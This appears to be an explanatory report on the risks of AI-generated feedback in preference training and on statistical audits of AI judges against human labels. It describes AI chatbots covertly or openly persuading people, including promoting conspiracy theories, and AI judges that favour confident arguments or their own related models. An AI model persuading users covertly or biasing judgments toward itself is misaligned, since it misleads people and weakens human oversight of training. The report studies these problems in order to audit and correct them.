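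Detectors do worse when an AI imitates a particular person. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) had an AI agent complete whole surveys in the style of real respondents, then looked for patterns across each set of answers, such as unusually even lengths. With the threshold set to flag 5% of human respondents by mistake, their method caught 27.7% of the AI submissions, compared with 12.0% for the best existing detectors. If 100 out of 10,000 respondents used AI this way, the method would catch about 28 of them and wrongly flag 495 others. Asking a language model whether a text looks artificial can be worse. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025), false-alarm rates on answers from before 2022 ranged from about 6% to over 40%, depending on the model.

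More than half of the AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data included a choice, a rating or an exact answer, but Prolific's detector for AI help covers only open-ended questions. The risk of losing payment doesn't deter people much either, since every worker got paid in the 60 cases where the instructions clearly prohibited AI and the researchers had decided on payment. Because a few workers account for most of the AI use, a developer would probably do better to check each rater's record over many tasks than to inspect individual labels.

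If the chatbot shares the judge's error, labels copied from it reduce the real weight of human data. If 30% of the human labels are copied, a nominal human weight of 10% is really 7%. If 1% are copied, it is 9.9%, and other problems matter more to the developer.

### People whose opinions AI has shaped

Raters who don't use a chatbot while working may still hold opinions they learned from one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) measured how much a single conversation can change people's views. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI moved their views 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

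Most of the AI's advantage appears to come from how much it wrote. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when limited to human message lengths and writing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were false.

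The effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people contacted again after five to ten months. This is reassuring for elections but less so for preference data, because raters choose immediately after reading. However, a rater usually sees two answers, and some of the persuasion may cancel out if they argue for opposite sides, though it may not if both come from a model with the same leaning.

#### Eight weeks of covert argument

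Chatbots have far fewer chances to persuade people in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a custom chatbot. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot for all eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

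| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on the attitude scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

Part of the explanation is that 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings for it. But people whose earlier chats had offered more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats had offered few, and were no more persuaded. A passing remark seems much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in experiments have not shown up in the real world.

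A few months of casual chatbot use is therefore unlikely to make most raters adopt the model's views wholesale, but the experiment offers limited reassurance for two reasons. First, the chatbot argued against each person's own view, so it pushed different people in different directions. A value error common to popular models would push everyone the same way, and averaging over more raters would not remove even a small shift. Second, rating resembles the experiment's open conversation more than it resembles casual use, because a rater may spend hours reading AI arguments about the questions they are judging.

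If raters absorb a fixed fraction of the current model's error, their labels correct less of it. In the toy recursion with a human weight of 10%, the error settles at 0.18 if raters absorb none of it and at 0.36 if they absorb half. If they absorb all of it, the error never settles.

#### Models of the feedback loop

The *lock-in hypothesis* describes a longer loop in which models learn what people believe and repeat it to them, and later models learn from those people. Existing beliefs, including mistaken ones, could then become harder to change.

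Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of people with personal AI assistants. V is a person's values, M is the assistant's picture of them, and E is the set of values that would best suit current conditions. In each step, with social influence and random exploration left out, they change as follows:

M(next) = M + λ(V − M)

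V(next) = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

The assistant updates its picture at rate λ and pulls the person towards that picture with strength α. The person also learns from experience at rate w. If E moves at a steady speed v, the equations imply that the person's values eventually trail behind it by

(v/w) · (1 + α/λ)

Without an assistant, the lag would be v/w. With α = 0.1, the lag is twice v/w at λ = 0.1 and eleven times v/w at λ = 0.01, where the assistant updates more slowly. If the assistant never updates, the lag grows without limit. Tomašev and colleagues therefore warn against aligning AI to a fixed picture of what people value.

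The result depends on α, which the researchers assumed instead of measuring. Velez and colleagues' experiment suggests that everyday influence is weak, but their chatbot contradicted people, whereas this assistant confirms what they already think, which they may resist less. The model's assistants also only preserve their users' outdated values. It leaves out errors that start with the AI, such as an AI judge overrating confidence.

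### People who change their minds anyway

Even without AI, a person's moral judgments are not fixed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that came up twice in every session. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

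People changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. This made them harder to predict. Models trained separately on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose repeated answers and apparent ways of deciding were both unstable than for people in whom both were stable. For a language model trained on everybody's choices together, the difference was 5 points. In three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also became significantly worse as they made more choices after the training data ended.

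Random changes of mind add only noise, which averages out with more labels. Changes that many people make in the same direction are more serious. In this experiment, people who gave stable answers tended to rely more and more on whichever feature they already considered most important. They might have been working out what they really cared about, or just getting tired. If they were tired, training on their latest answers would teach a model to ignore considerations that a rested person would weigh.

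#### When training should follow a change

A change of mind is moral learning if careful thought produced it or would support it, the same standard that defines a value error. Suppose a rater first prefers confident arguments about promises, then notices that several of them skipped a step and begins to choose hedged ones. Training should follow that change, but it shouldn't follow the rater's choices if they pick hedged arguments only at the end of a long shift because those are shorter.

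The choices look identical in both cases. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need people's reasons as well as their choices. A developer could ask raters who have changed their minds to explain why. The developer could also repeat the comparison on another day with the options in reverse order, then show the raters both answers and ask which they stand by. These steps would filter out much of the change caused by fatigue and inattention.

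Asking people to explain their judgments, repeat them a week later and say whether they prefer their new view to their old one would be less effective against persuasion by AI, because someone who has accepted a fluent but mistaken argument can sincerely do all three. The developer would also have to test whether the view survives a good objection and whether people who have never heard the AI's argument reach it too.

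Always preferring the latest judgment is therefore risky, but so is always preferring the oldest. Tomašev and colleagues mention a compromise by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who proposes giving weight to the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. A developer who keeps dated labels could weigh past and present judgments in a similar way, but would still have to choose the weights.

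### Philosophical questions

Philosophy is probably where raters and AI judges are most likely to make the same mistake. Imagine that a model writes this argument about a secret broken promise:

1. Breaking a promise is wrong because it lets down the person who relied on it.
2. Nobody will ever find out that this promise was broken.
3. So nobody is let down, and breaking it is not wrong.

The third line equates being let down with finding out about it. Some philosophers would defend that step, but it needs an argument, and the model's output doesn't include one. The gap is easy to miss among three confident paragraphs and a well-chosen example. If a rater and an AI judge both miss it, they will agree, and a developer comparing their labels will take this as evidence that the judge is reliable.

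There is little direct evidence on how AI's philosophical arguments affect raters, apart from the mismatch between argument quality and moral soundness in the Gemma experiment. The closest persuasion study is *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026). In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, AI could substantially raise or lower belief in a conspiracy theory, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the AI that argued for the conspiracy as more informative.

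In those experiments, telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the effect on people's beliefs. Both remedies are harder to apply to philosophical arguments. The first two lines of the promise argument could both be true, so a fact-checker would have nothing to remove. Someone must find a flaw before correcting it, and philosophers often disagree about whether an argument has one.

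### Ways to keep some judgments independent

#### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A developer could have raters judge a dilemma before they read any model's answer and again afterward. The difference would show how much the answer had changed their judgments. In the promise example, if the number of raters who call the secret breach wrong dropped suddenly, the developer would have reason to examine the argument closely.

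This method can't replace ordinary comparisons, because raters have to read a new model's answers to judge them. People who have committed to a verdict may also resist a good argument, so a first answer isn't necessarily better than a revised one. Nor can the method undo any influence AI had on raters beforehand, and about 63% of the 2,500 Prolific workers whom Sehgal and colleagues surveyed used ChatGPT at least weekly.

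Barring raters from using AI tools altogether also reduces accuracy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports two agreement rates for its preference labels: 81% and 76% when people worked without AI tools, and 87% and 77% when they worked with them. The tools helped most on objective tasks, where they could check facts. It would be sensible to allow them for factual questions but not moral ones, though many prompts involve both.

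#### Judgments from before chatbots

Only old judgments are certain to be free of chatbots' influence. Wang and colleagues built their test from three surveys collected before 2020 for a related reason, to be sure that people had written the original answers. A developer could ask new raters the questions from an archive of old judgments and compare their answers with the originals. A shift towards the position that current models favour would be a warning sign, although it wouldn't show whether people had been misled or had learned something.

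An archive has no judgments on newer questions or newer models' answers, and its raters had faults, as Anthropic's evasive early assistant showed. An assistant trained only on the archive would also never update, which is the extreme case in Tomašev and colleagues' model. Archived judgments are therefore more useful for detecting a shift than for deciding what a model should value. They would stop being useful even for detecting a shift if models learned the archive's answers in training.

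#### Expert deliberation

A small group of philosophers with a few hours to discuss the promise argument would be much more likely to find the missing step than a crowdworker with a few minutes. They could also write down their reasons, which would help a developer tell a considered change of view from a careless one.

The developer gives up scale, and probably representativeness too, since philosophers' values may differ from other people's. Deliberation can also spread a mistake if one member presents a persuasive AI argument and nobody spots the flaw. Knowledge of the subject offers some protection, but perhaps not much. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

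Some experts also use chatbots to answer surveys. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 155 researchers answered a survey about chatbot use by crowdworkers, and nine admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

#### Diverse panels

A panel drawn from different countries, age groups and moral traditions is less likely to share a local bias, but it offers less protection against an influence that reaches everyone. Hackenburg and colleagues split their participants in 14 ways, by characteristics such as demographics and politics, and found that AI was significantly more persuasive than human persuaders in 45 of the 49 resulting groups.

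A standard formula shows how quickly a common influence reduces the value of a large panel. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, then n raters are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, a panel of 100 is worth about five, and no panel of any size is worth more than that.

For this purpose, the most useful diversity among raters may be in how they use AI. A developer could recruit some raters who rarely use chatbots and others who rely on different chatbots, then compare their verdicts. A gap between the groups would not prove that AI had caused it, because people who avoid chatbots probably differ from heavy users in other ways, such as age or occupation. The developer also loses a single clear training target. If the panel splits over the promise argument, averaging the votes would hide the disagreement, and someone would still have to decide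 which side the next model should learn from.

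## Checking AI feedback against human samples

Human raters make mistakes, and AI may cause some of them, but a developer still needs raters to measure how far an AI judge's labels differ from theirs. In an audit, people relabel a random sample of the judge's comparisons, which can be as small as 1% of the total. This measures the judge's error directly, but it misses any mistakes that the raters share with the judge.

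### The steps of an audit

Suppose the judge that may overrate confidence has labelled 100,000 comparisons, each between a confident argument (answer A) and a hedged one (answer B). The developer wants to know how much more often the judge chooses A than people would.

1. The developer defines the population, for example every label that version 1.3 of the judge gave in March under one set of instructions.
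2. The developer divides the population into *strata*, which are groups such as subjects, and draws comparisons at random within each.
3. Raters see the prompt and both answers in random order. They don't see the AI label or the judge's reasons, which could influence them.
4. Several people label each comparison independently.
5. The developer calculates the judge's error in each stratum, with a margin of error.
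6. The developer acts on a threshold set before anyone saw the results, such as relabelling the data if the judge clearly favours A by more than three percentage points.

The result applies only to the population in step 1. If a quality filter has already removed some labels, an audit of the rest measures the labels the next model will learn from, but it may make the judge look better than it is.

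Stratified sampling helps when a group is small but important. If 2,000 of the 100,000 comparisons are moral dilemmas, a simple random sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of them. If the judge is wrong about 30% of the dilemmas, the 95% margin of error on that rate is about 20 percentage points with 20 dilemmas and about 5 with 300. A developer who audits 300 dilemmas and 700 other comparisons must weight the results by each group's share of the 100,000 comparisons. If the judge is wrong about 18% of the others, its overall error rate is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 18%, or about 18.2%. Without weights, the estimate would be 21.6%.

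Collecting several labels per comparison reduces careless errors. If each rater has an 80% chance of picking the answer that people would endorse after careful thought, and the raters' mistakes are independent, a majority of three raters picks that answer about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%.

### Agreement and its limits

An audit of 1,000 comparisons might produce these results:

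| | People chose A | People chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chose A | 500 | 130 | 630 |
| Judge chose B | 70 | 300 | 370 |
| Total | 570 | 430 | 1,000 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of cases in which the judge and the people made the same choice, here 80%. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, since a judge that always chose A would agree with people 57% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* allows for luck:

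κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the people chose independently, each picking A at their usual rate. In the example, p_e is 0.63 × 0.57 + 0.37 × 0.43, or about 0.52, so kappa is 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the judge that always chose A would score 0.

Raw agreement and kappa don't show whether a judge is biased. This judge chose A against people's preference 130 times and B against it only 70 times. If it had made 100 mistakes in each direction, it would have no overall preference for confidence, but raw agreement would still be 80% and kappa would rise only to 0.59. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) describes a real case in which one of four AI judges lacked the answer-length bias of the other three, and warns that a single accuracy figure can hide such differences.

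Agreement also depends heavily on which cases are in the sample. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes adversarial comparisons in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges agreed with the human labels on only 45.6% of these, worse than guessing, even when results were averaged over both answer orders. On the benchmark's easy comparisons, the median judge reached 89%. If adversarial cases made up 5% of a dataset, a judge with these two rates would agree with people about 87% of the time, and the developer might never notice the problem. A separate stratum for comparisons between a polished bad answer and a plain good one would expose it.

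People also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can score. On MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, two people agreed 64.6% of the time. A judge can still score higher than that. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier on the judges' internal activity, and it matched the human labels 75.6% of the time. This is possible because a classifier can learn the usual choice, whereas two raters may each depart from it. If every comparison is equally difficult, 64.6% agreement implies that each rater makes the usual choice about 77% of the time (0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.646), which is also the best score a judge could expect against one rater's labels.

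A judge that agrees with human raters 75% of the time could be close to perfect on one subject and poor on another, so the audit should report both this figure and how often the raters agreed with each other. Agreement among several AI judges can't replace either figure. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues that consensus among models is not the same as alignment with people, and the judges' shared failure on LLMBar is an example.

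### Correcting the judge's average

Across all 100,000 comparisons, the judge chose A 62% of the time. In the 1,000 audited cases, it chose A 63% of the time and people did so 57% of the time. The developer wants to estimate how often people would choose A across the whole dataset. By definition,

human rate = AI rate − (AI rate − human rate)

The developer already knows the AI rate for the whole dataset. The difference in brackets is known only for the audited cases, but because people audited a random sample, it is also an unbiased estimate of the difference everywhere. This gives the *prediction-powered* estimate:

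mean AI label in all cases − mean AI–human difference in audited cases = 62% − (63% − 57%) = 56%

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. It gives a slightly lower figure than the 57% from people because the judge happened to choose A more often in the audit sample than in the dataset as a whole. The method doesn't assume that the judge is accurate, and a bad judge only makes the estimate less precise.

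Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for its variance, which can be written as

p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

Here p is the share of AI labels that favour A, n is the number of AI labels, m is the number of audited cases, d is the share of those in which the judge and people disagree, and b is the average AI–human difference. In the example, d is 20% and b is 6 points:

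0.62 × 0.38 / 100,000 + (0.20 − 0.06²) / 1,000 ≈ 0.000199

The standard error is about 1.4 points, which multiplied by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points. With only the 1,000 human labels, the margin is 3.1 points. Adding the 100,000 AI labels therefore narrows the margin about as much as adding 230 human labels would. If the AI judge and people disagreed in about 25% of cases, the AI labels would not narrow it at all.

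A tuned version makes better use of a mediocre judge:

estimate = human rate in audited cases + λ × (AI rate in all cases − AI rate in audited cases)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain estimate, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI labels. The best value depends on how strongly AI and human labels correlate, and here it is about 0.6. Another approach is the *Rogan–Gladen* method, which is commonly used to estimate how many people have a disease from an imperfect test. It uses the audit to estimate how often the judge correctly identifies people's choices of A (88%) and of B (70%), then uses those rates to correct the overall 62%.

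| Method | Estimated share of A | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels alone | 62% | 0.3 points, ignoring bias |
| Human labels alone | 57% | 3.1 points |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 56% | 2.8 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered estimate | 56.4% | 2.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen estimate | 55.3% | 4.3 points |

The AI labels alone give by far the smallest margin and the worst estimate.

The decision in step 6 depends on the size of the difference. The judge favours A by 6 points, with a margin of error of 2.7, so the true figure probably lies between 3.3 and 8.7. That whole range is above the 3-point threshold, so the developer should relabel the data. If the range had included 3, the sample would have been too small to decide.

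Correcting the average leaves the individual labels unchanged, because the developer knows that the judge chose A about 6,000 times too often but not in which comparisons. A reward model trained on the remaining 99,000 AI labels would still learn to reward confidence, so the developer has to improve the judge's instructions, replace the judge, or have people label more of the data.

#### A test on Chatbot Arena

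Chen and colleagues compared these methods on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick a winner. They chose three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model, each with 414–494 human choices. They treated 90% of those choices as unknown, then used the remaining 10% and labels from an AI judge, either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2, to estimate how often users preferred Claude. They repeated this with 1,000 random samples and constructed 90% intervals, which should contain the true figure nine times out of ten.

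| Method | How often the interval contained the true figure | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels alone | Anywhere from never to almost always | Too narrow to trust |
| Plain prediction-powered estimate | Somewhat more than 90% | 35–44 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered estimate | About 90% | 27–30 points |
| Rogan–Gladen estimate | 100% | 76–96 points |

Intervals computed from the AI labels alone were never correct in three of the six combinations of judge and pairing. They did well when GPT-5.2 compared Claude with Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because the judge's errors in the two directions happened to cancel out.

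The corrected intervals were reliable but too wide to be useful, since each relied on only 41–49 human labels. The standard formula gives a width of about 23–26 points for that many human labels alone, so the AI judges seem to have added no precision. In simulations with more data, tuning made intervals 35–55% narrower than those from the plain method.

The judges' accuracy also varied with the pair of models being compared. Chen and colleagues added the rates at which a judge correctly identified users' votes for and against Claude, so a perfect judge would score 2 and one that guessed would score about 1. GPT-5.2 scored 1.46 when Claude faced Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 1.14 when it faced Qwen3-235B. These rough figures come from small samples, but they suggest that a developer shouldn't assume an error rate measured on one generation's answers will hold for the next.

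### Rare errors and targeted review

Random samples are poor at finding rare errors. If a judge makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 comparisons, the chance that 1,000 random checks include at least one example is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Suppose an AI judge makes a particular mistake in one of every 1,000 labels. Across 100,000 labels, the mistake would occur about 100 times, which could be serious if, for example, the judge preferred an answer that encouraged someone to harm themselves. The developer would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen labels to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example. Finding none in 1,000 checks shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, or 300 cases in the dataset.

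Raters also have to recognise the mistake when they see an example of it. If they notice it 80% of the time, the chance of finding it falls to about 55%. In the audit above, a single dangerous error would be one of about 200 disagreements, most of them harmless, so people would have to read the disagreements as well as count them.

Targeted review sends people the comparisons that seem most likely to contain errors. Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, developed a version that uses a few human checks to correct many AI labels:

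1. A reward model converts each comparison into a list of numbers that describes how the two answers differ.
2. A small neural network learns from the checked comparisons to predict whether people would agree with the judge.
3. The method passes this evidence on to similar comparisons that nobody has checked, and reverses the AI labels that it considers probably wrong.
4. People check the cases with the highest scores for uncertainty, expected usefulness and difference from earlier checks, and the process repeats.

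On 2,949 comparisons of answers to coding questions, the method raised GPT-5.4's agreement with human labels from 63.9% to 67.2%, using about 101 human checks. Four standard methods, each using 590 checks, made the labels worse. For a much weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B, agreement rose from 53.7% to 77.7% with about 279 checks, although results varied by almost 10 points across five runs.

Targeting the human checks contributed little. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the full method gained 3.33 points, compared with 2.80 when people checked random cases. When Zhang and colleagues left the neural network untrained, random checks worked better than targeted ones. Most of the benefit came from spreading the evidence to similar cases. Without that step, the method reversed more than 2,000 labels, and agreement fell well below its starting level.

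A developer can't use these targeted checks to estimate the judge's overall error, because people checked the highest-scoring cases instead of a random sample. If half of those AI labels were wrong, the error rate in the whole dataset could be 10% or 40%. Targeting can also miss errors that the judge makes confidently, as can sending people only the difficult comparisons.

A judge model's internal activity might help to choose which cases humans should check. Mukherjee and Sitaram's classifier, which uses this activity, reached 84.6% accuracy on the adversarial LLMBar comparisons, where the judges' own verdicts were right 45.6% of the time. Part of that success came from simple clues, since always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the classifier still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7%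 when they trained it on shuffled labels. The same approach can flag cases where the judge is probably wrong, though it needs human labels to learn from and access to the model's internal activity.

It makes sense to check a random sample to measure the error rate, search for dangerous mistakes as well, and keep the two sets of results separate. Of 1,000 checks, a developer might use 700 for the random sample and 300 for the search.

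### Audits that can stop at any time

A random audit can check some kinds of cases more often than others. A developer can check moral dilemmas with a probability of 50% and factual questions with a probability of 10%, as long as each audited dilemma counts as 2 cases and each audited factual question as 10. This weighting removes the distortion caused by uneven sampling. It works only if every case has some chance of selection, so it can't correct an audit that takes only the highest-scoring cases.

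Checking results as they come in can make a developer more likely to mistake an unbiased judge for a biased one. If the developer calculates an ordinary 95% interval after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as the judge appears biased, the chance of this mistake is about 14% instead of 5%. A 95% *anytime-valid* interval keeps this chance at or below 5%, however often the developer looks and whenever the audit stops.

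Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combine the two ideas. Their method learns which cases people's choices are hardest to predict for, and audits those more often. It then constructs the interval through a kind of imaginary betting:

1. For each possible value of the human rate, such as 70%, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that this value is wrong.
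2. After each new case, the gambler's money rises or falls according to a bet that would be fair if the value were right.
3. In a fair game that never lets the gambler go into debt, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20.
4. The method discards any value against which the gambler has reached $20. The remaining values form the interval.

The true value therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being discarded. This guarantee doesn't depend on the AI judges being accurate, because the cases to audit are chosen at random with known probabilities. In simulations, Gao and colleagues gave every judge the same bias, made their errors highly correlated, and made them all fail together on about 8% of cases, and the intervals remained valid. Inaccurate judges only increase the number of human labels needed.

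The researchers also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where they estimated that DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with users about 62% of the time. Their method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. But being able to stop at any time requires more labels. A developer who fixed the sample size in advance and checked the result only once would need about 360 random human labels for an interval of the same width, even without help from AI.

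In their simulations, auditing more often where the AI judges disagreed with each other needed markedly more human labels than auditing every case with the same probability. Auditing more often where the judges were uncertain made little difference, and the learned rule needed about 10% fewer labels. In theory, the best rule makes the probability of an audit proportional to the standard deviation of the human label, given everything known about the case beforehand. Disagreement between AI judges can be a poor guide to that standard deviation, because they may disagree on a case that people find easy or agree on one that divides people.

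The guarantee is limited in practice because it depends on human labels being free of error and the population of cases staying the same. A new model generation produces different answers, so its developer would have to start a new audit instead of adding to the old one.

### Judges that favour related models

In a series of models, the judge is often closely related to the model it assesses, which could lead to two kinds of bias. In *self-preference*, a judge rates its own answers higher than their quality deserves. In *preference leakage*, a judge favours a different model because that model learned from data written by the judge or a related model. Either bias could reward a new generation for resembling the old one.

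Measuring this bias requires human labels, since a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares each judge with both people and other judges. Suppose a judge prefers a related model's answers 58% of the time, while people prefer them 50% of the time and unrelated judges 53% of the time. The judge prefers them 8 points more often than people do, but unrelated judges also prefer them 3 points more often, so only the remaining 5 points are attributed to the relationship. By this measure, the bias was positive for most related pairs in the study.

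*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* used a similar calculation and found no such bias. It examined answers from three models, and the largest effect was 0.035 standard deviations, well within what chance would produce. The two studies used different models and tasks, so self-preference may vary between judges. Both calculations also subtract any preferences that AI judges share, so a judge with no self-preference could still favor confident arguments if every other model did too.

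Evidence on preference leakage is weaker. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied judges that can assess images as well as text. LLaVA-1.5 tended to favour two of its successors, which inherited substantial parts of its training process. One used LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, and the other used descriptions written by a closely related model. These models also share other features, so the data may not be the cause. Judges built on Qwen models favoured each other in 9 of 12 pairings, but nine or more would occur about 7% of the time if each result were a coin flip.

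*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested leakage more directly by training two small models on either 1,000 examples generated by Claude or a larger set, then having Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judge the results. If training on Claude's data creates favouritism, the scores Claude gave should have risen relative to GPT's with more data. No measure changed in the predicted direction for both trained models, and the two often moved in opposite directions. This counts against a bias that grows with more data, but the comparison would miss favouritism that had already reached its full strength at 1,000 examples.

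Using a group of judges may reduce self-preference. *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (2025) trained judges to follow the collective preference of several models, which reduced their preference for their own incorrect answers. This method would not remove an error that the whole group shares.

For now, developers should check for this bias rather than assume it is present or absent. This is fairly easy if a provenance record names the base model and the generator behind each answer. Developers can then audit comparisons involving models related to the judge as a separate stratum and see whether AI and human labels differ more there than elsewhere.

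### Measuring drift from a fixed starting point

A developer who compares each AI judge only with its predecessor can miss a slow change. Suppose each new judge favours confident arguments by two percentage points more than the last. With 1,000 audited comparisons per generation, the margin of error on the difference between two audits is about 4 points, so the developer would usually find no significant change. The tenth successor would differ from the first judge by 20 points, which a comparison of their audits would easily detect.

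*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) measures drift from the initial model because comparing each version only with the previous one could let short-term fluctuations hide a long-term trend. Its drift score combines four differences between a model's current and original answers: meaning (weighted 38%), statistical distribution (29%), format (21%) and vocabulary (12%). The process stops if the score exceeds a threshold, set here at 0.44.

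The experiment covered 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness, with up to 20 rounds of improvement on each. Average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. Truthfulness improved the least, by 3.8%. All 170 violations of the researchers' rules occurred in the truthfulness tasks, and more than half of them were fabrications.

The experiment is only loosely comparable to a series of models, because the researchers did not retrain Qwen3-8B between rounds. They gave it a new prompt based on feedback about its last answer, so no parameters or data passed from one model to another. The results are also inconsistent in places, with 27.5% of tasks reaching a stable result in one passage and 91.5% in another. The argument for a fixed reference point is sound without these results.

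Sahoo and colleagues measure drift from a starting model rather than error, and they acknowledge that their method may miss a fault the first model already had. If the first judge overrated confidence by six points and every later judge did the same, the drift would be zero, but a later judge without this fault would show drift even though it had improved.

People can settle which of these has happened, and a fixed starting judge makes their work more efficient. The developer has the first and the newest judge label the same 100,000 comparisons. Suppose they differ on 5,000. Only those cases can account for a difference in how often the two judges agree with people, because elsewhere they are either both right or both wrong. People then label a random 500 of them without knowing which judge chose which answer. If they side with the first judge 70% of the time, the newest judge's agreement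 with people has fallen by

5% × (70% − 30%) = 2 points

with a margin of only about 0.4 points. The mistakes that both judges make are outside this sample, so the developer still needs an ordinary random audit of each generation's labels to find them.

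## What the safeguards cost

Capping synthetic data, re-anchoring and auditing all need people to label comparisons, and a person's label usually costs far more than a model's. An audit needs only a few thousand labels, but maintaining a fixed human share of a large dataset can require hundreds of thousands.

### Human and synthetic data at equal cost

Most comparisons of human and synthetic data use the same number of examples of each. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) instead spent the same amount of money on each. They trained three open base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarising Reddit posts. Budgets for both kinds of data ran from $100 to $1,000, and they also tested a $13,000 budget for human data.

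They produced the synthetic data in three steps:

1. A model with 8 billion parameters took on a randomly chosen persona and wrote a conversation or a Reddit-style post.
2. The same model wrote two candidate answers or summaries.
3. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared the two 32 times in random order, and the majority verdict became the label.

This cost $0.0102 per helpfulness example and $0.0194 per summarisation example. Judging accounted for almost all of the cost, including $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on helpfulness. With one verdict per pair instead of 32, a helpfulness example would have cost about $0.0005.

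The human price of $1.30 per example is an estimate based on a 2022 project in which Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers who tried to provoke harmful replies. The project yielded roughly 39,000–45,000 examples. The price covers whole conversations, which take more work than choosing between two finished answers. The human data came from existing datasets. At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness examples.

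The researchers fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then trained it on the pairs with DPO. For each of 2,048 test prompts, an AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared the model's answer with a reference answer. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the model's answer.

Most of the improvement from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent. After that, win rates levelled off or fell. Olmo's helpfulness win rate dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000.

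Human data needed far more money than synthetic data to improve the models. Models trained on HelpSteer3, the best human source for helpfulness, stayed close to their untrained level up to $1,000. At $13,000, Llama and Qwen beat their best synthetic results, but Olmo did not. On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Small amounts made Qwen worse: its win rate fell from 41% to 20% at $300 and recovered only after about $7,800.

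Human datasets also differed greatly in quality. In one of them, SHP, preferences are inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models less helpful than they were before. A developer buying human data should check how people expressed their preferences, which is also worth keeping in a provenance record.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried mixtures with a total budget of $13,000, spending 95–99% of it on human data. Because synthetic examples are cheap, people supplied only about 13–44% of the helpfulness examples. The mixtures mostly did worse than the better of the two pure sources, and sometimes worse than both. On summarisation, Llama's win rate was 52–56% with mixed data, 59% with human data alone and 72% with synthetic data alone.

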